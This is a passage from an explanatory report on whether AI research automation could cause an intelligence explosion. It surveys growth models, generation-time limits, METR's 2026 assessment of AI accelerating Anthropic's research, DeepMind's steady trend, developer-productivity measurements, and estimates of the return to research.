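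Feedback loops can also run between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold as a "reproduction number", by analogy with the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. If companies learn enough from one another, it can exceed 1 for the whole field even if it is below 1 inside every company. This fits Hanson's picture of an explosion spread across many firms better than Yudkowsky's of a single project racing ahead.

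Adding loops together assumes that a strong one can make up for a weak one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes a related assumption, that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

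If only efficiency improves, research is eventually held up by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less computation for each. Each kind of progress therefore has its own threshold of 1, and an explosion requires both to exceed it, with the slower kind setting the pace. Both exceed it in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw uncertain inputs at random.

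Tadepalli's explanation of the threshold also works for the simpler models. If doubling research effort yields more than one doubling of research capacity, that is more than enough for the next doubling of effort, and progress accelerates. If it yields less than one, each round produces less capacity than the next round requires.

All of these models let a larger research effort speed up progress without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on the tools for dividing and combining their work, and improving those tools also takes research. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows,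 the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may just raise the growth rate to a new steady level. The historical elasticities alone therefore cannot show that automation will lead to an explosion.

### How long a generation takes

Ord distinguishes two kinds of explosive growth that the power law runs together. *Super-exponential* growth eventually overtakes every exponential, because its proportional growth rate keeps rising without limit. *Singular* growth reaches infinity at a finite date. With $\dot{A} = A^p$, any $p$ above 1 gives both. But consider

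$$\dot{A} = A \log A$$

Starting from 2, $A$ passes a million at about time 3 and is a 45-digit number at time 5. It grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. This could happen if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each of them became slightly more productive, in proportion to $\log A$, as their community grew. Ord admits that few equations of this kind fall between exponential and singular growth, and that a little duplicated work would weaken the feedback. The range between the two becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

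The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the *generation time*. If improvements in the $p = 1.5$ case take effect only every half unit of time, the level at time 2 is 8.8 instead of infinite. It then reaches about 4,100 at time 4 and 25 million at time 5, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps, each of finite size, have happened by any given time.

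$A$ can therefore reach infinity only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Times that keep halving, as in the 48-month series, meet this condition, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters much less. If generation times keep halving, adding just 1 to $A$ in every generation is enough to reach infinity. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get a matching result from a different model, in which any fixed delay in the feedback rules out infinity and leaves growth like that of $A \log A$.

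Doubling time, the usual measure of speed, combines how long each generation takes with how much it improves ability. A generation that takes one month and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. Doubling times can shrink toward zero while generation times stay fixed, if each generation multiplies ability by more than the last. Growth is then super-exponential, but ability does not become infinite in a finite time.

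Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades.

A minimum generation time can end super-exponential growth. In one example, every generation doubles ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of 3 months. The generations therefore take 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. The growth rate rises only while the generations are getting shorter. Once they reach the minimum, ability doubles every 3 months, a steady rate of sixteenfold a year. With a minimum of one month, the final rate would be about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects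 a last phase in which improvements run out and the curve flattens into an S.

This depends on each generation bringing the same proportional gain. If the gains kept growing, growth would stay super-exponential even with a fixed generation time, as in the example with half-unit steps. The length of a development cycle also matters in Burtsev's model. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of a small extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however much research a laboratory does. That is about 2.3-fold a year with six-month cycles and 11-fold with two-month cycles.

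*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines one way to shorten a generation. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in half the time. Forethought estimated very roughly that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve the training time as well, the laboratory must use a sixth doubling to speed up training. Acceleration then continues but takes about 20% longer.

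The delay is larger if full automation arrives before training runs have become shorter. In one version of Forethought's simple model, ability goes to infinity in about 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and in 16 months if it takes 100 days. As Forethought notes, real progress would reach some other limit before then.

### The objection that nothing reaches infinity

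Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post in a 2018 Princeton CITP series, that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows super-exponentially. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the growth rate of human output had risen for most of history. Population once grew at 0.001% a year, and later at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but said there might be room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, and that most people would call a large enough rise a singularity.

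In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with $p = 2$ to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, but the curve described a long stretch of history well. Ord makes a similar point in reply to the infinity objection. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and he thinks a model can be useful for part of a process even if it fails later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise predicts that growth will bend into an S-curve long before a singularity.

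A fast takeoff needs only a large finite gain in a short time. Suppose some physical limit stops all progress at $A = 400$. Going from 4 to 400 takes 0.9 units of time if $p$ is 1.5, 4.6 if $p$ is 1 and 36 if $p$ is 0.5. Growth with $p = 1.5$ is much faster even though $A$ never becomes infinite. But if the limit were 4, growing from 1 to the limit would take 1 unit with $p = 1.5$ and 1.4 with $p = 1$, and hardly anyone would call that an explosion. So a fast takeoff is possible under a physical limit only if the limit is far above the starting point, and the growth equation doesn't determine where the limit is.

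The type of growth also doesn't determine its speed. Felten's example is a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. If $p$ is only 0.5 but everything happens a hundred times faster, $A$ gets from 1 to 400 in 0.38 units of time, compared with 1.9 in the explosive case. Ord makes a related point about danger. If AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year. A fast takeoff can therefore happen without a total elasticity above 1, and may not happen even if the total is slightly above 1.

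### Telling the laws apart

Rising growth rates are not enough to show early on which kind of growth is under way. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would never reach infinity. An elasticity above 1 over some range is limited evidence for an explosion, because the elasticity may fall later. Fast progress alone is even weaker evidence. Burtsev notes that more chips and researchers can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback, and that feedback that has just passed the threshold may at first be too slow to notice.

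Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish acceleration from a steady pace. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and they arrive more often as ability rises. Suppose each one raises ability by 10% and $p$ is 1.39, the value they use for illustration. By their formula, an observer who knew the starting rate and saw every improvement would need about 30 of them to make the distinction with a 5% chance of error. By then, ability would have risen more than fifteenfold, and on average about two thirds of the time until it became infinite would have passed. Real observers have less information, because they see model releases, benchmark scores and research papers, not the individual improvements behind them.

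## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI does not yet do AI research as well as the best humans, so the first premise of the explosion argument is still a prediction. But AI can speed up research long before it matches them, and several groups have tried to measure how much it already does. This is hard for outsiders, because a company's best model may be helping to build its successor before the public knows the model exists, but one company gave outside evaluators access in 2026.

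### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how Anthropic does its research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal benchmark scores and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

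In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally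 well.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. However, the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, because their scores are inconsistent with a single jump followed by a return to the earlier pace. As Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could be read that way, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

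METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

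AI was still mostly an assistant. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

### How much a redacted finding is worth

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

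Outsiders can see the index scores and the range of 1.1 to 2.9, but the redactions hide why METR settled on a figure near 2. Outsiders have even less evidence for the 80% figure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration, but the estimate of AI's share rests almost entirely on METR's judgement.

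There are reasons to give that judgement some weight. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it was free to disclose whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. It had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

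There are also reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

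Anthropic's internal estimate was close to METR's. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, Benzinga (2026) reported, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too near the top for the tests to measure further gains. In the private version of the report, as Brinsa describes it, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it also called a true factor above 2 "plausible", and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between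 the two organisations is some reassurance, but they used much of the same data.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She reaches a figure of about ten in three steps:

1. **From overall progress to better algorithms.** Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, with two doublings from more training compute and two from better algorithms. Twice the pace means eight doublings. Training compute still supplies only two, so algorithms must supply six, three times as many as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
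2. **From better algorithms to labour.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, in which labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to $L^{0.5} \times E^{0.5}$. If $E$ stays on its old trend, tripling the rate takes $3^2 = 9$ times the labour. A factor of 2 to 3 in step 1 therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
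3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. At 2.5 times the old rate, researchers get through a year's worth in about five months, and the discoveries that remain take more work. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks, the uplift may need to be about tenfold.

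Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything they do sped up, including thinking, reading and talking. That is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

Each step follows from the one before, but the steps magnify any error in the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for different values, on the assumptions that training compute supplied half of the earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

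| Overall pace, compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace in this table, so the uplift could be anywhere from about 3 to 25 even before the third step. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the figure of 9 falls to about 7. Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is close to the uplift of about twelve that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but with a range this wide, agreement with one informal poll is weak confirmation.

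Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Whether such a speed-up can sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

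### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Cotra's second step assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company in Anthropic's position would have had every reason to increase it. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

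Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive. They have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip is worth $3^{0.55} = 1.83$ times as much to the company. If chips still cost the same, it pays to keep adding them until research compute has tripled too. Labour then multiplies the rate of progress by 1.83 and compute multiplies it by $3^{0.45} = 1.64$, which together triple it.

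The same happens with any other uplift. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% is the share that METR does not credit to AI.

If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's estimate of the uplift is also too high. Tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour if experimental compute stays on trend, but only three times if compute rises in proportion to labour.

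The formula describes what a company should do, and Tadepalli does not have figures for what Anthropic did. His result assumes that extra compute has a constant cost, which he thinks is probably false, because the company must either buy more chips or take them away from training and customers. A rising cost would increase AI's share, but by his calculation the share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into research. For that to raise AI's share to 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which he finds hard to believe of a laboratory that constantly reconsiders its use of compute.

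The interviews give Tadepalli some support. One researcher told METR that their work was no longer limited by code, only by ideas and compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but he notes that it did not rule out faster growth in research compute.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had fewer ideas ready to test and less use for the extra chips, so an estimate of how much slower its research would be without AI can reasonably credit AI with both effects. But self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to keep speeding up progress with a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is better for judging whether AI can do that, and it suggests that the feedback from AI is weaker than METR's 80% implies.

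Better data could narrow the disagreement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates compute. Regular figures could show whether growth in research compute sped up when progress did.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater compute and organisational investment.

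Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. He could have been thinking of newer models, and AI can contribute a great deal to each model without speeding up progress if it only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. For the period up to October, though, a measured trend is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

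AI wrote most of the code at both companies, yet one seems to have doubled its pace and the other reported no change, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much research has sped up. The difference may partly come from measurement, because the two companies use different indexes and the lowest estimates for Anthropic are close to no acceleration.

### What public models show

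In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, was near the limit of what the old set could measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

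The older trend was a doubling every seven months, so a doubling every 3.6 months is 1.9 times as fast, the same factor that METR found in Anthropic's index. But this match is weak evidence about the cause, because time horizons can rise this fast with little help from AI. By the figures that Anthropic cites, Claude's horizon grew about 22-fold in the year to March 2025, when Claude was writing only a few percent of the company's code. It grew eightfold in the following year, but that figure is very imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 allows anything from 3.5-fold to 44-fold), so it does not establish that progress slowed down.

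Part of the explanation may be how companies train their models. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of ability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted these areas, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for this measure and could have missed a change. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if a new training method devised by people had caused much of the acceleration in public scores.

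### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Human review has already become a bottleneck.

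Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but the company had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years saved would exaggerate the gain.

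Claude's progress is clearest on tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original program was and do not represent real savings in training, but they do show that AI now far outperforms people at one part of the research process.

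In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. Suppose coding takes up a fraction $\beta$ of a researcher's time and AI multiplies the amount of code by $M$, but does not help with anything else. With a Cobb–Douglas function, the uplift $U$ is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One objection is that faster coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The result also depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the output of someone who had spent half their time coding, and most of the eightfold increase in code would be of little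 use.

### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

A simpler approach is to ask the researchers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated an average uplift of about twelvefold from the best internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

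People may understand the question differently, and a fourfold gain on coding tasks is much less than a fourfold gain on everything a researcher does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, defines a fourfold uplift more strictly. Anthropic would have to be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up overall progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. That is well below METR's later estimate, so his forecast may have been too low, though his doubts about the poll were reasonable.

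People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. Between February and June 2025, METR tested this with experienced open-source developers working on software they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial is out of date as a measurement of AI, because coding agents have improved enormously since then. METR began a new one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the new trial would tend to underestimate the benefit.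 METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but the trial could not show by how much.

Evaluators can therefore choose between surveys, which people answer inaccurately, and experiments, which fewer people will join as AI gets more useful. Better surveys would help somewhat. In its May 2026 review, METR found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A poll result of four or twelve should not be used in a forecast without some independent check, though these flaws don't show that the uplift at Anthropic is small.

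### Forecasts of full automation

Even before the latest acceleration, observers disagreed about where the use of AI in research was leading. Newman, Khan and colleagues noted in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, that some took it as evidence that full automation was on the way, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Forecasts since then have varied by several years:

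- **February 2026.** Kwa published a simple model with eight parameters that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.
- **May 2026.** Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028.
- **November 2026.** The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI does. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.
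- **November 2026.** Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

The more recent forecasts predict earlier dates partly because the forecasters had more evidence. Kwa published his before Anthropic released its code figures and METR published its assessment. The forecasts also have different endpoints. A company that has automated 99% of its research still depends on people for the last 1%. Todd's extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining work about as smoothly as it did the earlier work. But the remaining work includes the most important parts of model training, where METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet contribute much on its own.

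## Whether each further improvement is harder to find

Even if AI takes over all of AI research, progress could slow down, because researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. The second premise of the explosion argument is that a gain in ability yields at least a proportionate gain in the rate of improvement. This premise fails if discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them. Economists have measured how quickly discoveries get harder in several industries, but only for research done by people.

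### Jones's model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In it, the rate of improvement depends on how much research people do and on how much they have already found:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $L$ is research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If it is 0, a fixed staff can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year, and if it is higher, their percentage gains shrink over time.

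Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast, which means that

$$\frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } L} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

This ratio is the return to research. Researchers can estimate it from just two growth rates, without measuring $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. If the return is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep growth steady. If it is 2, effort has to rise only 1.4-fold per doubling, and if it is 0.5, effort has to quadruple.

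*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity in several industries. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. As Thorstad recounts, research productivity fell so much that one doubling took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, but the doublings continued because the industry put so much more labour and money into research.

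Thorstad cites similar declines in other fields. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

### Why chips are a poor guide to software

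The 18-fold increase in research was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. That is a return to research of about 5, which makes the 18-fold figure weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. The industry had to hire the additional chip engineers because better chips do not create them.

Software that does AI research is different because improving it also increases the supply of researchers. If doubling its efficiency halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If chip research had worked this way, the number of researchers would have grown about two-millionfold over 21 doublings, while the number needed would have grown only 18-fold. Progress would have sped up even though discoveries kept getting harder.

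With researchers supplied in this way, progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1. Someone can therefore accept all of Bloom and colleagues' findings and still expect an explosion. But a return of 5 for chips doesn't imply a high return for AI software, which must be estimated separately. The comparison also assumes that extra AI researchers are as useful as the first ones, although they would all share the same chips for their experiments.

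Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed methods for making such estimates in 2024 and applied them to software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both this work and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that software progress would slow down if research effort stayed fixed, which means $\beta$ is above 0 for software too. Eth and Davidson still concluded, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* makes the stronger claim that a software explosion is more likely to accelerate than not.

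Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is compatible with Forethought's view, because ideas can get harder to find while the return to research stays above 1.

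In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden forecast the size and speed of a software explosion using returns from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They also had to guess how much full automation would speed up research at the start, and how far software could improve before it reached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

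The forecast is less dramatic than Yudkowsky's scenarios because a return of 1.2 produces only gradual acceleration. If $\lambda$ is 1, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so software must improve 64-fold before doublings come twice as fast. Most of the speed in the forecast comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. The percentages assume that full automation has already happened. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters, without that assumption, how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts).

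### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how useful AI must be in research before acceleration can sustain itself. They rearranged the condition that the combined feedback must exceed 1 into a product of three numbers:

1. **The return to research.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort also roughly triples. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates, $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$.
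2. **The response of ability to efficiency.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 in their units.
3. **The response of research effort to ability.** This is the percentage by which one extra index point raises research effort. Nobody has measured it, so they solve for it.

The product exceeds 1 if the third number is above

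$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} = 0.154$$

or about 15%. The reasoning is easier to follow in terms of a single index point. Gaining a point through better algorithms takes about 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort must then rise by about 15% to keep progress going at the same percentage rate. If an AI that is one point better supplies at least that much extra effort, the loop sustains itself. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a one-point gain, would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

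To estimate what AI actually contributes, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. By the end, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} = 0.087$$

or about 9% per point. The feedback is therefore 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half of what it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think that even this is probably too high, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely to be an overestimate.

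### How much the inputs could be wrong

In a METR note, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. For example, the threshold depends heavily on which published estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency is right. In the table, research effort always triples each year, and only the growth in efficiency varies.

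| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate covers everything that goes into a model, including the later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues calculated an uplift of 9%, which would be enough for acceleration to sustain itself under that estimate, but not under all of the lower ones.

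Research effort is also hard to measure. Its growth should be an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much a company spends on each. Companies don't publish these spending shares, and figures for total staff include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues assumed spending on running AI researchers was still small, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If these agents made up just 5% of research spending and their use kept growing at that rate, the return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to 21%.

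The figure of 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and index scores, so it assumes that better algorithms raise ability in the same way as more compute. That may be wrong if some algorithms only help at large scale. The ratio of two growth rates also equals the return to research only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. The method therefore becomes less reliable when people most want the answer, once progress starts to accelerate.

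### What the later uplift reports change

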